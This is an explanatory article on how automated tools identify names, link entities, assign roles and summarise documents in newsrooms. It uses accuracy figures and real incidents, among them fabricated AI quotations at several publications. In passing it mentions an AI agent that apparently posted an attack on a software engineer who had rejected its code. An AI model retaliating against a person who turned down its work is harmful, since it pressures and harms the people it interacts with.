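Small, fast taggers did much worse. The smallest English model in spaCy, a widely used free software package, scored 84.5% on OntoNotes, 57.2% on the worldwide articles and 41.9% on those from Indigenous outlets. If a newsroom in Nairobi or Port Moresby picked this model for its speed, the model could miss many names or tag them incorrectly.

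Adding about 750 articles from the new collection recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered the tagger's score on CoNLL-2003 by only half a point. Before doing this, a newsroom can measure the tagger's error rate on its own articles by having someone mark the names in 50 of them. At 20 names per article, that gives 1,000 names, enough to estimate a recall of 90% to within about two percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if mistakes cluster in a few articles.

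### Languages with less training text

Other languages can be harder even with the same amount of labelled text. The 2003 competition also had a German test, with about 207,000 words and punctuation marks for training, compared with 204,000 for English. When Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder combined the answers of five systems by majority vote, the F1 was 90.3% for English and 74.2% for German. A likely reason is that German capitalises every noun, so a capital letter is weak evidence that a word is a name. English name lists were also better.

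Models have had little text to learn from in many African languages. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) compares eight pre-trained models after training each on labelled text in the language concerned. Two, mBERT and AfriBERTa, scored 6 to 12 points lower than XLM-R-base on Wolof, Zulu or Ghomálá', a language of Cameroon, probably because mBERT's pre-training had covered few African languages and AfriBERTa was small. The best model was large and had been pre-trained on several African languages. The choice of model matters less in English, where the eight models that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned on CoNLL-2003 scored within a point of one another.

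A system can also transfer well to some languages and poorly to others. In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on to a Llama model to find where names begin and end, without deciding their type. Across 13 English test sets, it found 93% of the names. On Wikipedia text in other languages, with no further training, it found 91% in German, 87% in French and 85% in Spanish, but only 41% in Chinese. Morand and colleagues attribute the drop to how the mainly English Llama model splits up Chinese text and represents its grammar.

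Scores also vary widely within English, despite the 93% figure. On the ACE 2005 test set, the add-on found only 42%, largely because that test also counts pronouns and includes the word "the" in phrases such as "the president". Published scores for the same language are comparable only if the tests count the same things as names.

### Twenty names in one story

Scores above 90% look high until a program needs every name in a story. If it gets each name right with a probability of 95%, and mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of getting 20 names right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

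0.95²⁰ = 0.36, or 36%

Almost two thirds of such stories would have at least one mistake. The table gives the result for other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy per name | Stories with all 20 names right | Stories with a mistake, out of 50 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% | 44 |
| 95% | 36% | 32 |
| 98% | 67% | 17 |
| 99% | 82% | 9 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 5 |

In practice, mistakes cluster in the same stories. A tagger that doesn't recognise "Lindqvist" in the first paragraph may well miss it in the fourth, and a story from an Indigenous outlet in Oceania will probably contain several unfamiliar names. More stories are therefore free of mistakes than the table indicates, but the rest contain more mistakes each. An F1 of 95% also isn't quite the same as 95% accuracy per name, because F1 takes into account words that the tagger wrongly marked as names.

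The accuracy needed depends on how the names are used. Missing one name in 20 is a nuisance in an archive search, but in a brief about who has accused whom, a single wrong label can produce an accusation against a person who doesn't exist. A brief rarely needs all 20 names, which reduces the risk. If a program uses only three, and each is right 95% of the time, 86% of its briefs (0.95³) will have every name right. In a newsroom that publishes 50 briefs a day, about seven would still contain a mistake, and an editor checking only those three names in each brief would have 150 to check.

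## Working out whom a name refers to and what that person did

After a program finds the names in a text, it still has to work out whom they refer to and what each one did. In the invented item about the River Ash, Hope Lindqvist, the mayor of Northbridge, accused the company Mercer Grant of dumping waste. To write a brief about this, a program has to identify which real person and which real company the names mean, recognise that "she" or "the mayor" in a later sentence is Lindqvist, and record who made the accusation and who faces it. A mistake in any of these steps can make the story false, even if the program found every name correctly.

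### Two people called Okafor

Entity linking matches a name in a text to one entry in a database, often Wikipedia. The program first collects the entries the name could refer to, then ranks them. Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* that the ranking typically combines commonness, which is how often the name refers to that candidate in general, with how well the candidate fits the surrounding text.

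Suppose the Northbridge Gazette reports: "Okafor told the council that the waste permit had expired." The paper's database has two people called Okafor, the footballer who scored twice against Ashford and a council planning officer. In past articles, 95 of every 100 mentions meant the footballer. But the words "council" and "waste permit" suit the officer, and the program estimates that they are ten times as likely in a passage about the officer. It multiplies the two numbers for each candidate:

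| Candidate | Commonness | Fit with the text | Product | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Footballer | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 66% |
| Planning officer | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 | 34% |

The program picks the footballer, and a brief based on that link would wrongly describe him as advising the council on waste permits. The program would pick the officer only if the text fit the officer more than 19 times as well as the footballer (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Another sentence about the planning department might raise the ratio to 40, which would give the officer a product of 2.0 (0.05 × 40) and 68% of the total.

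If the estimates are right, this method makes the fewest mistakes overall, but most of them affect the less famous person. A program that ignored the text and always chose the footballer would be right 95% of the time, but it would misidentify the planning officer every time.

Provatorova and colleagues built a test to expose this bias. It has 904 ambiguous names, each shared by a well-known entity and a lesser-known one, in short extracts from web pages. Of the eight linking programs they tried, the best had an F1 of only 35% on the lesser-known entities. In one example, programs linked "Michael Jordan" to the basketball player even when the text mentioned machine learning, the field of a scientist with the same name. Two people averaged 96% on a small sample, but they had only two candidates for each name, while the programs could pick any entry. The programs did much better on lesser-known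 entities that didn't share a name with a famous one.

Those programs are now old, but the bias isn't limited to linking. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) tested programs that fetch documents for answering questions and checking facts. The programs were twice as likely to fetch wrong documents when the question was about the less popular of two namesakes. If a newsroom tool fetches the footballer's biography, a language model can summarise it accurately and still produce a background paragraph about the wrong Okafor.

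### How often programs link names correctly

*Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (Li, Galimov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sorts names into easy and hard cases. ReFinED, a fast linking program, handles the easy ones, such as "Washington" in a radio reporter's sign-off. For the hard ones, a language model chooses from up to 30 Wikipedia entries or answers that none fits. One hard case was "Target fell 1.52 or 3 percent to 48.77", where "Target" could mean the American retailer, its Australian namesake, a film or a publisher. The model chose the American retailer because the next sentence gave share price movements for Saks and Home Depot.

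The table gives accuracy on four collections of news articles. Where Li and colleagues tried several language models, it shows the best result. This slightly overstates the accuracy a newsroom could expect, because a newsroom would have to choose its model in advance.

| News collection | ReFinED alone | Language model for hard names | Language model for every name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE2004 | 84.0% | 87.5% | 88.3% |
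| AQUAINT | 86.3% | 86.4% | 87.4% |
| AIDA | 83.1% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| MSNBC | 86.0% | 90.5% | 90.9% |

Even when a language model handled every name, between 1 in 11 and 1 in 7 names had the wrong link or no link. On a collection of general web pages, the best accuracy was 73%. A newsroom could give the hard names to an editor instead of the model, but the system classed between 33% and 50% of the names in these news collections as hard.

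Most witnesses, shopkeepers and junior officials in local news have no Wikipedia entry. If Okafor the planning officer started work last week, the Gazette's database contains only Okafor the footballer. A program that must always choose an entry will then link every mention of the name to the footballer, however badly the text fits. The program therefore needs to be able to answer "none of these", which will often be correct in local news.

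### Joining "she", "the minister" and other spellings

Writers rarely repeat a full name, so a program also has to link later mentions to earlier ones, a step called coreference resolution. Consider this example: "Lindqvist met Anna Marsh, a director of Mercer Grant, on Monday. She said the dumping had stopped." If "she" is Marsh, a company under suspicion is defending itself, but if "she" is Lindqvist, the mayor is withdrawing a complaint. A rule that chooses the nearest woman's name would pick Marsh, while a rule that chooses the subject of the previous sentence would pick Lindqvist. Most readers would guess Marsh, but a careful editor would ask the reporter. Job titles can also be ambiguous, because "the minister" in a March article may not be the same person as "the minister" in a June one.

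Names also have to be joined across articles. NewsExplorer, the European Commission's multilingual news system, compares the pairs and triplets of neighbouring letters in two names. Steinberger and colleagues give the example of Iyad Allawi, a former Iraqi interim prime minister, whose surname also appears as "Alawi". Here is a simplified version of the calculation, using the surnames alone:

- "Allawi" has 9 pairs and triplets, and "Alawi" has 7.
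- They share 6: "al", "la", "aw", "wi", "law" and "awi".
- Their similarity is 6 ÷ √(9 × 7) = 0.76.

NewsExplorer treats two names in the same group of articles as one person if the similarity between their spellings is above 0.7. The method fails when spelling is a poor guide to identity. "Joseph Ratzinger" and "Benedict XVI" are the same man but share no pair of adjacent letters, while the two presidents called George Bush have almost identical names. Steinberger and colleagues let users correct such cases by hand.

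### The prosecutor, the defendant and the victim

Once a program has identified the people, it has to assign them roles. Take an invented notice:

> Northbridge District Attorney Ruth Keane has charged Peter Lowe, 34, with the robbery of Tom Avery on March 3.

The word "charged" indicates the type of event, and the program fills in a record with a field for each role. The last column shows one way this could go wrong.

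| Field | Correct record | Faulty record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brought the charge | Ruth Keane | Peter Lowe |
| Accused | Peter Lowe | Ruth Keane |
| Alleged victim | Tom Avery | Tom Avery |
| Alleged offence | Robbery | Robbery |

The program found all three names and linked each one to the right person, so it would get a perfect score on both tasks, yet its output identifies the prosecutor as the accused robber. This mistake is easy to make with English headlines because they leave out "was", so "District attorney charged" means that the attorney is the defendant, while "District attorney has charged" means that the attorney is prosecuting someone. Prosecutors' notices also tend to name the prosecutor first, which causes errors in any program that treats the first person named in a crime story as its subject.

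Something very similar happened in 2024 at Hoodline, the local news site that later repeated the Sacramento Bee's false wildfire report. Its San Jose edition published a story under the headline "San Mateo County DA charged with murder amid ongoing search for victim's remains". The district attorney, Stephen Wagstaffe, had not been charged with anything. His office had announced on X that a local man would face trial for murder.

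Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* relays a Bluesky user's explanation of the error. The X account was named "San Mateo County District Attorney", and the post began with the defendant's name. When software ran the two together, the result looked like a title followed by its holder's name. The published story called the defendant the district attorney. Any editor should have questioned this, because the story also said that the district attorney's office had helped to arrest him.

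Hoodline mistakenly accused a district attorney of murder in a news story, then added a note blaming a "typo" that had created "ambiguity about the fact that the DA and the accused are two different people", according to Futurism's *AI-Powered News Site Accidentally Accuses District Attorney of Murder* (2024). The story carried an invented reporter's byline with a small "AI" icon beside it. A Techdirt writer who lives in the county saw the story in Google News and did not notice the icon.

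Looking up the county district attorney's name would have revealed the mistake in seconds. A newsroom could also set its software to hold for review any crime story in which the accused runs the office that issued the notice. Prosecutors are occasionally charged with crimes, but an editor should check such a story anyway.

### A photograph for an unnamed man

Unlike Hoodline's source, the source behind BNN Breaking's best-known mistake could not name the accused for legal reasons. On October 11, 2023, BNN, a news site based in Hong Kong, published an article headlined "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct". The picture showed Dave Fanning, a DJ and presenter at the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, who had no connection with the trial. According to RTÉ, the article stated that the accused man's identity was "withheld due to legal restrictions". A court later acquitted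 the accused man.

MSN, Microsoft's news portal, also carried the article. The article was on the default homepage for users of Microsoft's Edge browser in Ireland for hours, according to The New York Times' *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* (2024). A BNN employee told the newspaper that BNN had used an AI chatbot to paraphrase another site's report. The newspaper presumes that the software then added a stock picture of a "prominent Irish broadcaster", but the exact cause is not public.

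If that is what happened, the software treated a description as if it were a name. The description fits many people, so the correct result was no photograph, but a program that ranks candidates by commonness will favour the most famous.

BNN's staff at first checked the rewritten articles by hand, but the tool was soon producing hundreds or even thousands a day. The founder, Gurbaksh Chahal, told one journalist to concentrate on stories that already had many readers, such as those on MSN. A false accusation in such a story has already begun to do damage before anyone checks it. BNN also made a more ordinary identification mistake in February 2024, when it reported that a tavern in Hampton Beach, New Hampshire, was closing. It had apparently confused the tavern with one of the same name in South Boston that was up for sale.

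Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft for defamation. In January 2024 an Irish High Court judge allowed Fanning's lawyers to serve the claim on BNN in Hong Kong, but put off deciding whether they could also serve it on Microsoft's American parent company. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary argued that it was only an intermediary for the article, according to The Irish Times (2024). BNN stopped publishing that April and deleted its articles. There seems to be no public report of a judgment or settlement.

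Journalists working without AI can make the same mistake. After a mass shooting at a Texas outlet mall, a man with the same name as the gunman sued several media organisations, alleging that they had used his photograph to show the killer, Law&Crime reported. His lawyers named Fox News first in the suit, but they were wrong to accuse it. Fox had held back the photograph because it had not verified it, according to MLRC's *Fox News Dismissed from Lawsuit in Less Than 90 Days* (2024).

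### Finding events and dates

A program cannot assign roles in an event that it has missed. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models find events and times. The models had to list every time expression, such as "Monday" or "five years", and every event word, such as "announced" or "killed", in news articles from the TimeBank collection. For comparison, the researchers also used hospital notes. The table shows F1 scores for four of the models, each given a few worked examples in the prompt.

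| Model | Times in news sentences | Times in whole articles | Events in news sentences | Events in whole articles | Events in hospital notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82% | 79% | 82% | 66% | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80% | 80% | 71% | 65% | 27% |
| Mistral 8B | 85% | 74% | 76% | 57% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 70% | 68% | 29% | 29% |

The models handled times better than events, and every model did worse on events in whole articles than in single sentences. When also prompted for explanations, Qwen3-235B scored 89% on times in sentences. Mistral Large, the best prompted model for events in whole articles, scored 71%. A newsroom might therefore get better results by splitting articles into sentences before giving them to a model, but it would then have to work out separately whom each "she" refers to.

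The prompts used examples from news, and the models missed at least two thirds of the events in the hospital notes. A larger model did not always help, as the small Mistral model did better on the notes than Llama 4 Maverick. Newsrooms may have similar problems when they process police logs or court lists, which also use clipped phrases and specialist vocabulary.

These scores also overstate how reliable the programs would be in published work. The test gives partial credit for incomplete answers and does not check who did what or which date a phrase refers to. Suppose an article from Thursday, November 5, 2026 reports that police arrested a man "on Tuesday", meaning November 3. If another site republishes the text on November 11 and a program counts back from that date, it will put the arrest on November 10. The program would still get full marks in this test because it found the word "Tuesday".

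### Where a wrong link does little harm

Such mistakes are tolerable in many newsroom tasks because a person sees the result before any reader does. According to TheWrap, The New York Times has an eight-person AI team that helps reporters with large document releases such as the Epstein files. Banks have similar needs, and *JEL* (2025) describes a JPMorgan system that links people and companies in the news to the bank's database for staff who follow them.

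Suppose a reporter is searching 100,000 leaked documents for the planning officer Okafor, who appears in 100 of them. The program returns 158 documents, of which 95 concern the officer and 63 concern the footballer or someone else. Its precision is 60%, but at a minute per document the reporter can sort them in under three hours. The five documents it missed are a bigger worry, because the reporter will not know they exist. For this kind of work, it makes sense to accept more wrong results in order to miss fewer right ones.

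Archive tagging, in which software attaches the names of people, places and organisations to old articles, works in much the same way. Someone who searches the archive for the officer and finds a match report will skip it. NewsExplorer's users could click on an unfamiliar name to see the titles the press had used for that person, along with associated keywords and countries. This gave them a fairly good idea of the person's background.

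A program that publishes its output needs a higher threshold than a search tool. In the first Okafor example, the officer had a 34% share. A search tool could show every document with a share above 20%, so the reporter would see that one. A publishing tool might require 99% and send everything else to an editor. The newsroom would also have to check that links with a 99% share are right 99 times in 100. It would need to check this separately for little-known people, because an average dominated by footballers and ministers would hide the errors about everyone else.

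Even 99% accuracy is too low when a story accuses someone of a crime. At that rate, a site that publishes 50 crime briefs a day, each naming one suspect, would accuse the wrong person about once every two days. The harm to that person far outweighs the effort of making a phone call or checking the original notice, so an editor should confirm every suspect's identity and role before publication.

Tags that are harmless in an archive can become dangerous when other software uses them. A photograph of Dave Fanning tagged "Irish broadcaster" is correctly labelled and useful to a picture editor, but a program that automatically illustrates crime stories should not have access to it.

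## AI summaries, quotations and drafts based on documents

A language model can get every name and number in a summary right and still change the document's meaning. To shorten the text, the model leaves out some words and rephrases the rest, which can obscure who made a claim, how sure they were or exactly how they put it.

In an invented example, the minutes of a council meeting record a remark by Hope Lindqvist, the mayor of Northbridge, who has accused the company Mercer Grant of dumping waste. An AI tool summarises the minutes, and an editor later asks it to shorten the summary.

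| Version | Text | Who makes the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes | Lindqvist said she feared that Mercer Grant's waste might have reached two of Northbridge's wells. | Lindqvist, as a fear |
| Summary | There are concerns that Mercer Grant's waste has reached two of Northbridge's wells. | Nobody in particular |
| Shortened summary | Mercer Grant's waste has reached two of Northbridge's wells. | The newspaper, as a fact |

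All three sentences name the same company, the same town and the same number of wells. A program that checked only names and numbers against the minutes would pass the third, even though in it the newspaper itself accuses Mercer Grant of polluting the wells. An editor who compares the third sentence with the summary, and not with the minutes, will see only routine tightening.

### Three tools and 300 documents

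Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested what happens when journalists ask questions about a collection of documents. They gathered 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. In July and August 2025 they gave five prompts to three tools, running each one on 10, 100 and 300 documents.

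Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took in the whole collection, about 923,000 tokens, at once. ChatGPT (running GPT-5) and Google's NotebookLM use retrieval instead. A program searches the documents for relevant passages and gives the model only those. NotebookLM also attaches citations to its answers. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100 documents per project, so it produced 10 responses, and the other two produced 15 each.

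The researchers' prompts ranged from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a narrow request for the arguments in the Supreme Court case, point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers. One of the researchers then checked each sentence of every response and marked the hallucinations.

| Tool | Responses | Responses with a hallucination | Hallucinations | Hallucinations per response |
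| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) | 6 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) | 24 | 1.6 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 6 | 0.4 |
| All three | 40 | 12 (30%) | 36 | 0.9 |

The paper reports the percentages and the average number of hallucinations per faulty response (1.5 for ChatGPT, 4 for Gemini and 3 for NotebookLM), and multiplication gives the totals. One passage swaps the response counts for ChatGPT and Gemini. The counts above follow the paper's description of its method and are consistent with its statement that the five worst hallucinations were 14% of the total (5 ÷ 36).

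ChatGPT and Gemini gave faulty responses about equally often, but Gemini made almost three times as many errors per response. Gemini's errors came in groups, so a journalist who stopped checking a response after finding one would have missed three more on average.

Half of the 36 hallucinations were moderate, which in this study means false but plausible. The five worst were fundamental distortions or complete fabrications. In one of those, ChatGPT described a possible TikTok ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that was not in the document it cited.

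Precise questions did not prevent errors. One prompt asked the tools to compare just two documents, the Supreme Court case and a Washington Post article about it. ChatGPT and Gemini both hallucinated on this prompt at every collection size they could handle, producing five of their ten faulty responses.

Most of the errors had nothing to do with wrong names, numbers or dates. Hagar and colleagues started with a standard list of hallucination types, but almost everything they found went under "miscellaneous". Two patterns then emerged:

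- The tools described documents in ways that nothing in the text supported. They called an article "written for a general audience", for instance, or a court filing "intended for legal practitioners".
- The tools turned one person's opinion into a general statement. A senator's view at a hearing became an undisputed fact about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes the response kept a hedge such as "is seen as" but left out who saw it that way.

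The paper concludes that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations". That fairly describes most of the errors, but several responses also contained fabricated quotations, which are invented facts about what somebody said.

The percentages are rough because the study covers one subject and 40 responses, and a single person marked the errors. Hagar and colleagues call the findings directional. If the 12 faulty responses had been spread over the 40 by chance, NotebookLM would have had two or fewer about 7% of the time, so its advantage is probably real but not certain. The reason for it is also unclear, because ChatGPT uses retrieval too and did no better than Gemini. All three products have changed since the summer of 2025, so the kinds of error are a better guide for newsrooms today than the error rates.

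An editor who checked only the names and figures in a summary would have missed most of these errors. To catch them, the editor has to read the original document and see whether the argument appears there and, if so, whose argument it is.

### How invented quotations reached print

A reporter can loosely paraphrase a source in a news story if the story presents the words as a paraphrase, but putting them in quotation marks makes a false statement about what the person said. Three news organisations published loose paraphrases as quotations in the first half of 2026.

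On April 14 The New York Times reported that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had secured a majority in parliament after several Conservatives joined his Liberals. It quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling the defectors "turncoats" in a March speech and telling them to resign their seats that night. Poilievre did not say this. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, describes the remark as a summary of Poilievre's views "that A.I. rendered as a quotation" and adds that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. The Times did not name the tool or publish the prompt, so it is unclear whether the reporter had asked for a quotation or a summary.

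The correct quotation, from a speech in April, is on the same subject but makes a different point. In it, Poilievre argues that voters should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). The invented version would therefore not have been a fair paraphrase of the speech, even without quotation marks.

The Times did not look for the quotation in the speech before publishing it. Within a day, a reader had checked and told the reporter on Bluesky that the remark was not in any of Poilievre's March speeches, according to The Walrus' *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (2026). The Times corrected the article on May 1, 17 days after publication. By then the quotation had also appeared on page A7 of the printed paper, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to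 Pierre Poilievre*.

On February 13, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about an AI agent that had apparently posted an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer who had rejected its code. The reporter, Benj Edwards, was ill in bed and wanted exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. He used an experimental tool meant to extract "relevant verbatim source material", according to Harrison Dupré in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. The tool would not process the blog post, which described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words.

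Shambaugh instead guessed that an AI tool had failed to open his blog, which blocks AI programs from collecting its text, and had made up the quotations, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Edwards' account, in which ChatGPT was given the real words and changed them, is more likely because he was there and Shambaugh was not. Comparing the quotations with the blog would have caught the error in either case, but Edwards said he had not done this before copying them from his notes into the draft. Ars Technica took the story down two days after publication, once Shambaugh had pointed out the error, and later fired Edwards.

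In a worse case in May, the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article that quoted some people who did not exist. The article was about a report by Denmark's economic council on whether water treatment or a pesticide ban was the cheaper way to protect drinking water. According to Tobitt, the journalist used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but that article was not in the tool's input. The tool produced quotations anyway, and they filled much of a seven-paragraph passage that Berlingske later deleted.

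The passage quoted three professors. A journalist at another Danish paper, Information, could not find two of them. The third shared a name with a real researcher, who worked at a different university and had never spoken to Berlingske, according to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026). Searching for the three names on the universities' websites would have exposed the problem. *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports that Tom Jensen, the editor-in-chief, said Berlingske's journalist had used an internal tool against the paper's guidelines.

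Berlingske's tool probably invented these professors because it had been told to summarise experts but had none to summarise. The tools in the TikTok study usually preserved names, probably because they had real documents to copy them from.

The same article also misquoted the council's report, though this error was much smaller. According to the printed quotation, in translation, treatment "must become very cheap" before it would be preferable to a ban. The quotation matches the original sentence except that it omits "despite uncertainty about both estimates" from the middle, which makes a tentative comparison read like a firm one. Few readers would have noticed, since the printed version is fluent, on the right subject and close to what the council wrote.

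People can repeat this mistake for months. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Gemini to summarise reports for a blog about journalism, then quoted from the summaries. The Dutch newspaper NRC found quotations it could not verify in 15 of the 53 posts. Vandermeersch had noticed false quotations in two articles in late 2025 but did not correct them. One of the people misquoted described the affair in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026).

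An AI tool can also copy a source's wording into a draft without attribution. In January 2026 The New York Times published a freelance book review with passages that resembled an earlier review in The Guardian. The reviewer said an AI tool had put the Guardian's material into his draft and he had failed to spot it. Comparing the draft with the book would not have revealed the copying, because the borrowed sentences may well have described the book correctly.

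### CNET's compound interest

A draft can attach a correct number to the wrong thing. In November 2022 the technology site CNET began publishing short personal finance explainers drafted by an AI system that CNET had designed. Editors outlined each explainer, then expanded and edited the draft. After outsiders found mistakes in January 2023, CNET audited all 77 explainers and corrected 41 (53%).

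The best-known mistake was in an explainer on compound interest. Vice reprinted the correction. The example was a deposit of $10,000 at 3% a year, and the article told readers that they would earn $10,300 in the first year. The sum is simple:

- Balance after one year: $10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300
- Interest earned: $10,300 − $10,000 = $300

The figure of $10,300 was correct for the saver's balance, but the article gave it as the saver's earnings, overstating them by a factor of 34.

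The next example in the explainer had the same fault. CNET's corrected figure there is $304.53, which is what the deposit earns if the bank adds interest every day:

$10,000 × (1 + 0.03 ÷ 365)³⁶⁵ − $10,000 = $304.53

Daily compounding therefore earns an extra $4.53 a year. An explainer on compound interest is meant to show small differences like this, which are hard to see when both figures are $10,000 too high. The correction also covered a wrong monthly payment on a car loan and two mistakes about savings products.

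Connie Guglielmo, then CNET's editor-in-chief, said an editor had reviewed each of these articles before publication. The error in "$10,300" is easy to miss because readers expect that number near "$10,000" and "3%". To catch it, the editor had to check what the figure measured as well as the arithmetic.

The count of 41 overstates how bad the articles were. Guglielmo said that only a few needed substantial correction and that others had incomplete company names, transposed digits or vague wording. A model released in 2026 would also be very unlikely to get this example wrong. CNET's case is still useful because it is one of the few in which a publisher checked everything a tool had written, including articles nobody had complained about. At Berlingske, by comparison, an outside consultant reviewed the journalist's other articles since January and found small errors in four, none of them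 connected with AI.

### Matching quotations with the source

Since the words in a genuine quotation must appear in the source, an ordinary program can check them without understanding them. A tool built on this principle works as follows:

1. The reporter loads the source, such as the transcript of a speech.
2. The language model picks out passages that seem relevant.
3. A separate program searches the transcript for each passage, ignoring differences in line breaks and styles of quotation mark.
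4. If it finds an exact match, it shows the reporter the passage with the sentences around it. If not, it discards the passage.

A stricter version numbers every sentence in the transcript and has the model return only the numbers. The program then copies the matching sentences, so the model cannot change their wording, though it can still choose an irrelevant one.

A program that checks quotations should require an exact match with the source. All 19 words of Berlingske's misquotation appear in the council's original Danish sentence, in the same order, so a program that counted shared words would score it at 100%. An exact search finds no match, because the phrase about uncertainty comes between the first word and the second in the original. When a reporter shortens a quotation and marks the gap with an ellipsis, the program can search for the two parts separately, and an editor can look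 at what the reporter left out.

The timing of the check also matters. Edwards was using a tool for verbatim extraction, but the false quotations came from a different program that he had opened to solve a technical problem, so a check built into the first tool would have missed them. A newsroom should instead run the search on the finished article, so that it covers everything in quotation marks. The program would then need every source, including interview transcripts, and would have to hold back any quotation for which the reporter had supplied no source, which would have stopped the Poilievre remark and the quotations attributed to the three professors.

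String matching can miss a quotation taken out of context. Suppose Lindqvist told the council, "Mercer Grant insists the water is safe. I don't believe it." The words "the water is safe" are in the transcript, so an article that quoted Lindqvist as saying them would pass. Someone still has to read the surrounding sentences. Ars Technica has avoided this problem by banning the use of AI to extract any material that the site attributes to a named source.

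### Links and closed collections

Most of a summary is paraphrase, so its exact wording won't appear in the source. The usual safeguard is to link each sentence to the passage it is based on. *How can AI agents support journalists' work?* (Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila, 2025) describes one such tool, TeleFlash. The researchers first interviewed twelve journalists, most of whom covered the war in Ukraine, about the large volume of posts on the messaging service Telegram. The journalists wanted help with filtering, translation and summaries, but none would accept a tool that did not show the original posts.

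Every morning TeleFlash collected the previous day's posts from more than 170 Telegram channels and picked out those with chosen keywords. One of OpenAI's GPT models then summarised them in English and Finnish, with a clickable link to the original post after each point. Maltezos and colleagues describe the links as a help with verification, not a form of it. A link proves that a post exists, but the journalist has to open it to learn whether it supports the summary, and then judge whether the post itself is true.

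How much a summary's links to its sources help depends on the length of those sources. If a summary has twelve points and each links to a short post, checking them at 30 seconds each takes six minutes. A link to a hundred-page court ruling saves very little time unless it leads to the right paragraph. It is also uncertain how many journalists would click the links. Only eleven of more than thirty invited journalists joined the TeleFlash trial, and they gave almost no feedback, although the researchers could see they were opening the reports.

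Newsrooms can also restrict a tool to documents they have chosen. This should keep out stray material from the model's training or the web, such as the Guardian's book review, but the model can still make mistakes about the chosen documents. Gemini made errors even with the TikTok collection in its input, as did NotebookLM, despite its citations.

Such restrictions also depend on staff following them. In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken published a fact box about an author with wrong claims about his books and prizes. Politiken had a tool that wrote fact boxes from its own archive, but someone had used an open AI tool instead, and nobody had checked the result. Berlingske's journalist did use an internal tool, but didn't give it the article it was supposed to summarise. A simple software rule that blocks summaries when no document is supplied could prevent Berlingske's mistake.

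None of these designs directly catches an opinion restated as fact. If every sentence in a summary has a link, a program could catch some of these errors by flagging sentences that contain no words such as "said", "feared" or "might" when the linked passage does. In the Northbridge example, it would flag "Mercer Grant's waste has reached two of Northbridge's wells", because the minutes contain all three words. It would miss "There are concerns that" unless it also checked that the speaker's name was still there. It would also wrongly flag sentences whose attribution is in the previous sentence, and an editor would have to clear these one at a time.

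## Checking stories before publication

Programs can match quotations or flag missing attributions, but people still have to do part of the checking, and their time is limited. A newsroom can approve a template once, read every story, read a sample, or have software check each story before a person does. Newsrooms often combine these checks because each misses different errors.

| Check | Good at catching | Likely to miss | Staff time |
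| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving a template once | Misleading or libellous wording, faulty rules | Wrong data, unforeseen combinations of sentences, events with no field in the data | Once per template |
| Reading every story | Odd results, poor news judgement, claims the reader knows to be false | Plausible errors that the reader doesn't look up | Grows with every story |
| Reading a sample | Faults that recur in many stories | A single error in an unread story | As much as the newsroom chooses |
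| Software first | Unfilled fields, altered quotations, numbers that disagree with the source | Errors in the source itself, anything the program can't compare | Little per story, plus time spent on false alarms |

Approving a template takes the least work per story. RADAR, the Press Association's local news service, once produced 50,000 stories in three months, according to *AI-powered journalism*. The agency planned about 250 versions per template, so that many stories would require approving about 200 templates. But approval can't correct a one-sided dataset, and the same article reports Anya Belz's warning that bias can enter stories from their source data. For example, if one police force records stalking more thoroughly than its neighbour, the stories will make its area look more dangerous, even though every number matches the dataset and would pass any validation of the feed.

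Someone who reads every story can judge whether each one misses the point, but unless they check it against the source, they will catch only what looks wrong. CNET's editors had worked on all 77 of its AI-drafted explainers before the site had to correct 41 of them. An ESPN editor published a recap whose headline named the wrong winner.

Checking a sample of stories usually reveals common faults but can miss rare ones. If a broken rule affects half of all stories, a sample of ten will almost certainly include one of them. But if an editor reads 100 stories and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.05). A newsroom that publishes 200 stories a day would then publish six faulty ones a day on average.

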